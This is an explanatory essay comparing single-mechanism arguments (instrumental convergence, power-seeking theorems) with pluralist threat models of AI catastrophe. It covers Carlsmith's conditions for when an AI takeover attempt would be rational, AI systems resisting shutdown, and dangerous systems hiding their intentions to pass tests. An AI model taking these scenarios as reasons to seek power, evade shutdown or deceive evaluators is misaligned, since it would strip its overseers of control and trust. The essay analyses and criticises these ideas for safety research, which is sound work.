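# Single-mechanism and pluralist threat models in arguments about AI catastrophe

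## What a threat model is, and what it means to rely on one mechanism or many

A threat model is an account of what could cause a given harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. The term comes from computer security, where engineers protecting a system begin by asking who might attack it and how. AI safety researchers also use it for accounts of how advanced AI could bring about a catastrophe, including one that nobody intends. These accounts take two main forms. A single-mechanism argument derives the risk from one process, which its proponents expect to operate in many different AI systems. A pluralist case derives the risk from several failure stories, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The two forms often appear in the same document, but they go wrong in different ways.

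### The basic terms

The term "threat model" comes from security, and some people still use it in a narrow sense that assumes an attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer's safety framework that defines threat modelling as identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce catastrophic outcomes. This definition excludes harms without a threat actor. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that some AI risks involve no clear threat actor and prefers the term "risk pathway modeling". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keep the older term but widen it to cover both how people could exploit or misuse a system and how it could otherwise cause harm. A comparison of threat models needs this wider sense because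 several of the accounts in dispute involve no attacker.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a complete threat model for AI into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build the powerful system, and a risk model describes how that system then leads to catastrophe. The utility maximiser, an imagined agent that always picks the action scoring highest on some measure of value, comes with a risk model in which the agent plans to gain power, survive and gather resources. That risk model suggests remedies, such as building agents that maximise less hard, but without a development model nobody can say how likely such an agent is. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, provides a development model but no risk model. It is a plausible way to build powerful AI, but on its own it does not show what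 would go wrong.

A failure story is one route to catastrophe, made up of an initiating event, the safeguards that fail and the final outcome. Chin breaks the risk of AI-assisted weapons into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (someone releases a chemical or biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). A full failure story would also include why the safeguards failed. For example, the developer's monitoring might have missed the requests, and a laboratory supplier might have filled an order without checking it.

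Philosophers of science deliberately define "mechanism" broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for it. One of its examples is the greenhouse effect. Visible and ultraviolet light from the sun passes through the atmosphere, but the Earth radiates mostly infrared, which certain gases absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. The definition doesn't require regularity, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once. Arguments about AI need a stronger definition, on which a mechanism is a process that would produce the harm in the same way wherever its conditions hold. These arguments have to generalise from cases people understand to systems nobody has built yet, and a process that worked only once would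 give no basis for doing so.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues or does and what its developers intended, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues allow the relevant intentions and values to be those of users or of society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan, counts only harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, though it interprets "knowingly" broadly. Under this definition, an AI agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake but is not misaligned. Misalignment also does not necessarily mean loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that sufficient safety measures might still contain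 a misaligned system, although researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one.

Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* similarly includes both premature extinction and the drastic and permanent destruction of potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that extinction alone is too narrow because it leaves out a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never recovers, and a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, instead propose reserving "existential risk" primarily for extinction, since most of the AI debate is about extinction. The threshold for "catastrophic" is lower, and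 for Chin several million deaths would meet it. Two people who each put the risk at 5% may therefore disagree substantially if only one of them counts a permanent AI-run dictatorship.

### An example of each form

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an argument they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, which relies on a single mechanism. It starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. In their example, a system built to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. On this view, many capable, goal-directed systems would tend towards power-seeking, behaviour that gains or keeps the ability to shape what happens, here at the expense of human control. Some would succeed, and the resulting conflict over resources and influence could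 be catastrophic for people. People might deploy the systems anyway, under competitive pressure or because the systems looked safe in development. The argument applies widely because very little in it depends on what a system's final goal is.

A pluralist case can start from Shah and colleagues, who sort the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. A pluralist would argue that a hacker with a powerful model, a system working against its developer, and escalating competition that nobody controls could each cause a catastrophe, and that humanity has to avoid all of them. Shah and colleagues group the risks by remedy and do not claim that the categories are fully separate. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a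 criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's servers, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

### Chains and lists

Four ideas from probability are enough to see how the forms differ.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose it snows on 20 of 100 winter mornings, and a train runs late on 15 of those 20 and on 12 of the other 80. The train is late on 27 of the 100 mornings, so the probability that it is late, written P(late), is 27%. The probability that it is late given snow, written P(late | snow), is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

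Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If each of two smoke alarms fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, they fail together one time in a hundred. But if both alarms are on the same mains circuit and power cuts cause every failure, they fail together one time in ten. The power cut is a common cause, a condition that makes several failures more likely at once.

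A chain is an argument whose steps must all hold for its conclusion to follow. A hiker reaches a mountain hut only if the ferry runs (90%), the bus is still waiting given that the ferry ran (80%), and the path is open given both (50%). The probability of arriving is the product:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

The conditions after the bars matter. Multiplying the three plain probabilities would be right only if the steps were independent.

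In a list, any one of several routes is enough to produce the outcome. A dog gets out of a garden if any of three gates is open, and each gate is open on 10% of days. The dog stays in only when all three are shut, so if the gates are independent, the probability of an escape on a given day is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the gates are open only when one visitor leaves all three open, the probability is 10%. If no two gates are ever open on the same day, it is 30%.

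The Problem of Power-Seeking presents a single chain of steps. A pluralist case is a list of such chains, since each failure story in it has steps of its own. Adding a story cannot lower the total probability of catastrophe, while adding a step to a story may reduce that story's contribution to the total but cannot raise it.

### Four senses of "reliable"

One of these arguments can be more reliable than the other in at least four senses, and an argument may be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another.

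It can mean that the conclusion is probably true. The support this requires depends on the conclusion. "AI will cause a catastrophe" needs very different support from "AI poses a risk worth taking seriously", which may be true even if the catastrophe never comes. Bales and colleagues advise reading the arguments they review as attempts to establish plausibility, which is well short of proof or very high probability.

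It can mean that the probability attached to the conclusion is well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about a fifth of the days for which the forecast was 20%. There is no such record of existential catastrophes to check forecasts against, and some researchers decline to give a number at all. Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. In their scheme, "weakly plausible" means that low-quality evidence points towards the risk, not that the risk is unlikely. They decline to combine the eight grades into one estimate because nobody has shown that the eight properties together would be sufficient, and there is no validated model of how they combine. Multiplying six guessed probabilities together gives a precise figure that the evidence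 may not support.

"Reliable" can also describe an argument that survives the failure of one premise. Argumentation theorists distinguish linked arguments, whose premises support the conclusion only when taken together, from convergent arguments, in which each premise supports it separately. *Using Argument Types* (2002) gives an example of a convergent argument with three premises. One loses its force once surgeons use anaesthesia and provide good aftercare, but the argument can still be strong on the other two. Chains resemble linked arguments and lists resemble convergent ones, though *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) questions whether the intuition behind the terms captures a real difference. A chain can also survive the loss of a step if something else can take its place. For example, Bales and colleagues observe in a footnote that people might deliberately give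 AI systems power-seeking goals, in which case the danger would not depend on instrumental convergence. But an argument that can lose a premise is not necessarily more likely to be right. A chain of two near-certain steps fails if either step is false, yet it may be a much better argument than a list of ten far-fetched stories, which loses little if one is false.

Finally, it can mean that the argument points to safeguards that work. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo gives the example of AI-designed bioweapons, where the best policy may depend on who would use them. Releasing powerful models openly looks reckless if the worry is terrorists, but it might help defenders if the worry is states, which will have the models anyway. A safeguard against one route to catastrophe can also make another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue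 that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although alignment need not do so in principle.

Even in ordinary cases, a claim can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. "Some building in this city will catch fire this year" is almost certainly true, the fire service's records yield a good estimate of how many will, and doubts about any one cause of fire don't undermine the claim. But a caretaker can't use it to decide what to repair. "The frayed wiring in our boiler room will start a fire" may well be false, and it loses its basis if the wiring turns out to be sound, but a caretaker who hears it knows exactly where to go.

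### The same risk at two levels

The difference between one mechanism and many is sometimes only a difference in the level of description. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, so accounts at different levels don't compete. In an example from a UC Santa Barbara explainer, a bank's chief executive is one component of the mechanism behind the bank's behaviour, and the chief executive's own behaviour has a mechanism made up of training, experience, motives and so on.

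Bales and colleagues give three ways in which AI systems might come to hold great power: by far outstripping human abilities, by sheer numbers (software is easy to copy), or because people hand power over to systems that do useful work. One author could describe power-seeking as a single tendency and another as three failure stories without disagreeing about the facts. But the second author would miscalculate the risk by treating the three stories as independent. If AI systems turned out not to seek power, the stories in which they seize it by superior ability or by numbers would both fail.

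The handover story might hold even if the others fail, because people can give up control to systems that never sought it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI for important decisions gradually erodes human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. A usable test, then, is to remove the mechanism and see whether the story still works. If it does, the story belongs on the list as a separate item; otherwise it is a more detailed account of the same mechanism.

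Many stories may also share an underlying cause. Competition between companies or governments can lead one developer to release a model before checking what criminals could do with it, another to deploy a system whose goals nobody has examined, and an institution to delegate decisions it no longer understands. These are separate stories of misuse, misalignment and passive loss of control, but fierce competition makes all three more likely. Published threat models can also overlap in their reasoning. In 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed existing accounts of existential risk from misaligned AI and concluded that many of them made similar arguments and that researchers might agree more than their disputes suggested. The review covered only misalignment, so it does not show how much misuse or structural stories overlap with the rest.

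A single-mechanism argument requires the harm to come about by the same process in each scenario, so a common cause is not enough. Competition makes each scenario more likely, but the process that leads to harm differs. A safeguard that stops a stolen model from reaching a terrorist, for example, does not help a ministry whose staff have forgotten how its decisions are made.

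## Setting out the single-mechanism argument

In most single-mechanism arguments about AI, the mechanism is instrumental convergence. Its best-known statements are Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both hold that someone who knows nothing about an advanced system's final goals should still expect it to try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis, which says that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily have decent goals.

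Neither paper discusses power itself in much detail. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that the word suits the whole list because survival, resources and information all increase what an agent can bring about. Using one word for the list made the argument easier to state, but also easier to accept without checking, because "AI systems will seek power" can mean several things.

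### Three claims of increasing strength

Bostrom calls a value convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for agents with many different goals, in many different circumstances. From this Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the definition from the inference, and adds a further claim that an argument for catastrophe needs and Bostrom's definition lacks:

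1. Power would help with most final goals (the usefulness claim).
2. Most capable agents would pursue power (the pursuit claim).
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity (the catastrophe claim).

The usefulness claim is the easiest to defend, and it is trivially true if power means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if you give up nothing to have them, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent robots will carry them.

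The claim that an agent will pursue power doesn't follow from the claim that power would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad would also find money useful, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Whether an agent pursues something depends on how much time and effort it would take, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and what else the agent wants. The phrase "the system will be incentivised to gain power" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean either that having power would be useful or that pursuing it would be rational.

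Some defenders answer that a superintelligent system would acquire power so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis rules out. This seems only partly right, because some drawbacks, such as the time needed and the risk of failure, do shrink with ability for nearly any agent, though others, such as having to deceive people despite disliking it, don't.

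The catastrophe claim is stronger still. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for money, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad criticizes a six-premise version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which the usual support for the catastrophe claim is that AI systems will be misaligned. But misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. The argument depends on systems that give human disempowerment far too little weight, or that value something else so highly that it outweighs every other concern.

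Thorstad doesn't think the standard examples support so strong a conclusion. In one of them, developers rewarded a simple agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Russell imagines something much worse, a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because human trials are the fastest way to cure cancer. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by "cure cancer", but weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means and the opportunity. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes understanding that something is wrong from having any motive to avoid it.

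### A theorem about most reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuition with proof. They model an agent moving between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies where the agent goes from each state. An optimal policy earns the agent the most reward possible, with later rewards counting for less if the agent is impatient.

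In a small example, an agent can end in any of four states, where it then stays permanently. In three of them, a library, a workshop and a garden, it goes on working, and the fourth is shutdown. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so its best choice is whichever final state has the highest reward. If the four rewards are 9, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states, and shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of these. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of the reward functions, and staying on is best for the rest.

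Any four different rewards give the same count. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. In their theorem, "most reward functions" means most of these shuffled versions, whatever values they start with. They prove that if one action leads to a set of options containing a relabelled copy of the options another action leads to, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. Shutdown leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so fewer shuffles usually favour it than the alternative.

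The paper also gives power a number. The power of a state is, roughly, the best average reward the agent can get from there on, averaged again over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, V\* is the most reward it can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula removes because the agent can't control it. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A room with two states, where the agent can stay in either or move between them, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The paper's main example has another room with two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other before returning to it.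 For a very patient agent that starts in the state where it can stay, that room's power is about 0.58.

These results are exact, but they concern optimal policies for arbitrary rewards. They do not establish which rewards developers will choose, or what a neural network learns from training on them. A network that scores well in training may have learned something quite different from the optimal policy, as Thorstad stresses in the earlier paper. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible in practice.

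An agent that wants to save the whales has more power, in their sense, when it is better placed to save them, whether or not it has power over people. Tarsney gives an example in which everybody has complete power at once. A group of very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, and any one of them could get any topping just by asking. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. This plausibly describes humans and a misaligned AI, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The paper does conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that it offers little argument for this step, which the catastrophe claim needs.

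### Dreamland

Thorstad's most inventive reply keeps the theorem but replaces the single shutdown state with a group of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

In the small example, suppose Dreamland has twelve states. The agent can then finish in any of fifteen states, three outside Dreamland and twelve inside. If the rewards are interchangeable, each of the fifteen is equally likely to be the best, so the best state is a harmless one inside Dreamland 80% of the time. Shutdown was best 25% of the time, though in both cases the agent ends up doing nothing to anybody.

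Defenders can accept this result, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Defenders can instead say that no sophisticated agent would fall for it, because twelve ways of counting sheep all amount to the same activity. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but points out that it also undermines the original count. If the agent treats twelve states as one, then the number of states on the map is not a guide to what it will do.

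The objection can be answered with a smaller concession than Thorstad suggests. If the agent's goals are about the outside world, it is indifferent between the states of Dreamland but not between the many ways of arranging the outside world, which restores the difference between staying on and shutting down. But this answer adds a premise about what the agent wants, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such premise. The Dreamland example shows only that counting states can't settle whether a trained system would accept shutdown, or would enter Dreamland if offered it.

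Thorstad has a more general objection to counting. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could, in principle, have had the opposite values and robbed her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most shuffles of that person's values favour a crime. This doesn't make a crime more likely, because upbringing and moral learning don't shuffle values at random. Carlsmith relays a similar point from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a car from the factory to break down. Developers choose training data and rewards with some care. How much control that gives them over the result is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting possible reward functions.

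### How far ignorance about goals can go

Gallow grants the defenders more than Thorstad does, and asks whether a superintelligent agent would tend to seek power if its desires really were a random draw from all possible desires.

The answer depends on how the agent's desires are drawn at random. Gallow assumes that every possible world is equally likely to satisfy the agent, that pleasant and unpleasant surprises are equally likely, and that how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds however the actions differ, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone.

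Gallow does find three tendencies. First, the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, it has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Second, in many simple decisions, the agent is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. Third, it leans towards actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one each day, and taking a prize ends the game. If the agent's liking for each prize is random, the first has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with four final states, and this third tendency is the best-supported part of the classic idea.

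But an agent that prefers to have more choices later need not be careful about its own survival. Gallow describes a game where the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if it survives. All else being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, because most of the possible plans start with playing. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

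The result for pairs of actions is less damaging to the classic view than it looks. Suppose an agent has a hundred complete plans, and ninety of them begin with making money. Even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, the best plan overall would still begin with making money nine times in ten. When commenters raised a similar point, Gallow replied that there are two opposing effects. An early step that opens up more plans is more likely to begin the best one, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger.

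The assumption that likings are independent is also hard to believe. An agent that likes one world full of paperclips will probably like another. Gallow responds by asking the objectors which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair request, and answering it requires a claim about what AI systems will want. Bales and colleagues make the same demand of both sides, since Gallow's negative results depend on random desires just as much as the defenders' positive results do.

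The critics disagree about which items on Bostrom's list survive criticism. Gallow thinks the preservation of desires is the most plausible, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin challenges an earlier step, arguing that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal and doubting that the accounts philosophers have offered support the dangerous conclusion.

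Tarsney defends the pursuit claim, within limits. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a set of odds the agent can give to the possible outcomes. There are three formal grades of convergence. In the weakest, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the one with less. In the middle grade it is more likely to, and in the strongest it is practically certain to. The middle grade holds if one option offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones, and the strongest holds if that option widens the range in every direction, as more money might.

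Real options can rarely be ranked so neatly. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between a veto and a push. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The push lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should take the veto, which guarantees it a good result, because the push would give it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants just one of the four outcomes should take the push, which gives it a 1/2 chance rather than 1/3. We therefore can't predict the choice from a ranking by power unless we also know what the agent wants.

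This problem mostly goes away in one situation, when an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. That power would give either sort of agent almost everything it wants. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

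### The assumption that takeover is easy

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* starts from the extreme case of an AI system that tries to take over the world, and lists what would have to be true for the attempt to be rational.

The system must be able to make plans and carry them through, its plans must drive its behaviour, and takeover must be among the options it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for takeover to be worth the trouble. A system that has to deliver coffee in five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. Carlsmith thinks developers will build systems with most of these features, because people want assistants that can run a week-long project. The argument is weaker on the time horizon, because training a system to make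 money over the next year gives it no obvious reason to care about the far future.

Then come the incentives. Carlsmith's factors are how good the best peaceful option is for the system, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. One way to put them together is this. Let B be the value to the system of its best peaceful option, S the value of a successful takeover after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods, F the value of a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. If S is greater than F, an attempt is rational when

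p × S + (1 − p) × F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F)/(S − F).

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system (S) and a failed one is worth 0 (F). If the peaceful option is worth 10, a takeover is worth trying when its chance of success is above 10%. If the peaceful option is worth 99, the chance has to be above 99%.

Classic analyses, above all Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, assume that the system could take over very easily and in many different ways. Then p is close to 1, and almost any small advantage of S over B is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Scruples against lying or killing don't help much, because the system can find a route they don't cover. Bostrom relies on the assumption of an easy takeover when he argues that a system with the goal of making at least one paperclip would take over so that it could check and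 recheck that the paperclip exists. If the attempt had a 1% chance of ending with the paperclip destroyed, the plan would be much less attractive.

Carlsmith still considers the situation "extremely scary" if some systems really will be able to take over that easily. But the argument relies very heavily on this premise. When takeover is hard or the routes are few, the outcome depends on exactly what the system wants and what it refuses to do, and even fairly crude training against deception might be enough to close off the remaining routes.

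Two people who commented on the post disagree, in effect, about B. One expects the values of such a system to overlap so little with human values that its best peaceful option would be worth almost nothing to it, so even a modest chance of success would justify an attempt. The other thinks a system could sell its labour, get rich lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips, while avoiding a wasteful and dangerous war in which other AI systems would also have reasons to fight it. Instrumental convergence does not bear on this crux, which depends on what institutions offer AI systems and on how greedy the systems are.

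Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as their proponents traditionally state them, but objects that they come nowhere near establishing a high level of risk, although many presentations have treated them as nearly enough. A simpler worry remains, which is that AI systems may become more powerful than people, and it may be hard to be sure that their goals don't differ from ours in subtle but important ways. Garfinkel takes this worry seriously but isn't sure that anyone can turn it into a rigorous argument. On this view, the classic theses are a necessary part of the case, but the larger task, still unfinished, is to show that they apply to the systems people actually build.

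### The defenders' replies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the danger lies in which plans work, not in the details of a mind. They reject the terms of much of this debate, in which critics ask what a particular mind will want. Plans for difficult, long-running tasks tend to work better if the planner stays in operation, has plenty of resources and gets past whoever is in the way. Anything good at finding plans that work will find plans like these. Similarly, two chess programs with completely different designs will both protect their queens because doing so helps them win, and neither programmer had to make the program fond of queens.

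The reply adds that a system without such tendencies would be less capable, or other systems would soon outcompete it. For example, an agent that stops at the first obstacle finishes fewer tasks, so its developers train it to be more persistent, or its customers move to a rival product.

This argument is better than the one from random reward functions, and it avoids several of the objections. It doesn't depend on counting states, so the Dreamland objection doesn't apply. The point about car parts now supports the argument. Developers do select the systems they want, but they select for getting things done, and on this account that selection brings the dangerous tendencies with it.

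The argument gives less support to the catastrophe claim. Whether a plan works depends on everything the planner cares about. Someone who wants to earn money honestly won't rob a bank, however good they are at planning. A chess program defends its queen but doesn't try to stop anyone from switching off the computer. To get from persistence at a task to the disempowerment of humanity, the argument's defenders need a further premise, that developers will fail to make systems care about limits on their behavior as well as the task.

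Proponents of the single-mechanism argument give reasons to think alignment is difficult. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues consider giving a system negative feedback whenever it seeks power. Because power-seeking often leads to results that the training rewards, this could teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is looking closely. Carlsmith describes a related worry about firm rules, that a capable system will find some action that does the harm without meeting its own definition of "lying" or "killing". Both concerns are serious, but someone could dispute them while accepting every claim about which plans work.

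Tarsney offers a more modest defence. An argument for concern doesn't need convergence to be nearly certain, because an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Tarsney also considers agents that simply dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, a built-in dislike of power is no more likely than a built-in liking for it, so the overall tendency to seek power could remain. This reasoning holds only while we know nothing about those preferences. Developers who train a system to accept correction are trying to make the dislike more likely than the liking, and the argument then depends on whether they succeed.

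### What would count against it

With the missing premises put back in, the argument has five steps, and each of them could turn out to be false.

| Step | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers build systems that plan towards outcomes over long periods. | The most useful systems do long tasks without any long-range goals of their own. |
| More power would help with the goals these systems actually have. | Training mostly produces short-term goals, or goals about how to act and not about what happens in the world. |
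| The systems act on this. | Capable systems with a cheap and unwatched chance to gain resources or avoid shutdown leave it alone. |
| They would go as far as disempowering humanity. | Systems take small advantages but respect limits, and go on respecting them as the stakes rise. |
| Some of them could expect to succeed. | Takeover stays difficult, with few routes, for the systems people actually build. |

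Yudkowsky and Soares's version is harder to test than it appears in the table. If a capable system behaves well, a defender can say that it isn't capable enough yet, that it is hiding its intentions, or that a less restrained competitor will soon replace it. Each answer could be true, but if a defender can choose among them after seeing the result, no single system's good behaviour could count against the theory.

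The answer that a dangerous system would hide the danger can be reasonable, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose someone thinks a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and gives it a test that a safe system always passes. If a dangerous system would recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass only lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 47%. If a dangerous system would pass just 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 17%. Defenders can therefore reasonably give little weight to a pass on the first kind of test, but not on the second. Nor can they treat a failure on either test as strong confirmation of danger while insisting that a pass could never have been evidence of safety.

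The claim about restraint is the most testable part of the theory, because it predicts that restrained systems will be less capable. Developers could train two versions of an agent, one of which reliably accepts interruption and takes no more access than it needs, and compare how many long tasks each completes. If the restrained version completed as many as the other, and this remained true as both became more capable, the claim would be false at those levels of capability. If customers also stayed with the restrained version, the prediction that rivals would soon outcompete it would be in doubt too. A defender could still say that restraint only limits systems at some higher level of capability, but this would be a testable prediction only if the defender named the level before anyone built a system that reached it.

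## Setting out the pluralist case

A pluralist case has no central premise like the claim about restraint, so no single experiment could refute it. If one failure story turns out to be wrong, the others survive, provided they are separate. This is an advantage, but it also invites carelessness, because a list is easy to lengthen and a long one looks strong. To be testable, each story needs a stated final outcome, the steps leading to it, and some observation that would count against it. It also has to differ from the others in more than wording.

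### Early departures from a single story

For a long time the standard story was a takeover by one superintelligent system. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) offered two others in its place. In one, society uses AI to pursue whatever it can measure, such as profits or reported crime, until people can no longer steer towards things they care about but can't measure. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and during some crisis many of them fail together. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) placed the cause outside any individual system. Critch imagined that, without any single machine rebelling, automated companies could come to trade mostly with one another, grow beyond the control of every regulator and use up resources that humans need.

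Both posts were still about people losing control to AI systems. They barely covered terrorists or dictators using AI that works perfectly, a threat that most later lists include.

### Ways of dividing the list

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) divides the risks by source: malicious use, a race between companies or states, organisational failures, and rogue AIs. This division helps in deciding who should act, since a regulator can intervene in a careless laboratory and an alignment researcher can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a very similar set of four and also describes seven channels through which harm could reach civilisational scale, among them infrastructure, cyberattacks, military escalation and biological weapons. The 28 combinations of source and channel are not separate scenarios, because several sources can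 contribute to the same event. For example, a disorganised company might release a faulty system early because a competitor was about to release its own, and the faulty system could then cause a blackout.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as in the usual takeover story. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In stages borrowed from systems analysis, a disturbance spreads through connected systems, its effects compound one another, and the whole changes suddenly once it passes a threshold. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance,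 economic upheaval and the loss of rights have all worsened together, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Kasirzadeh argues that none of these five troubles would be enough alone, so they are parts of one story rather than separate entries in a pluralist list. The steps of that story must all hold, though they may hold in many different combinations.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* divides the subject by line of reasoning. Some of the ten are close to failure stories:

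- competent agents pursue goals that are bad for humans;
- AI speeds up the invention of catastrophic weapons and spreads access to them;
- AI gives some people the power to impose a future that most others would hate;
- competition pushes everyone into something nobody wanted.

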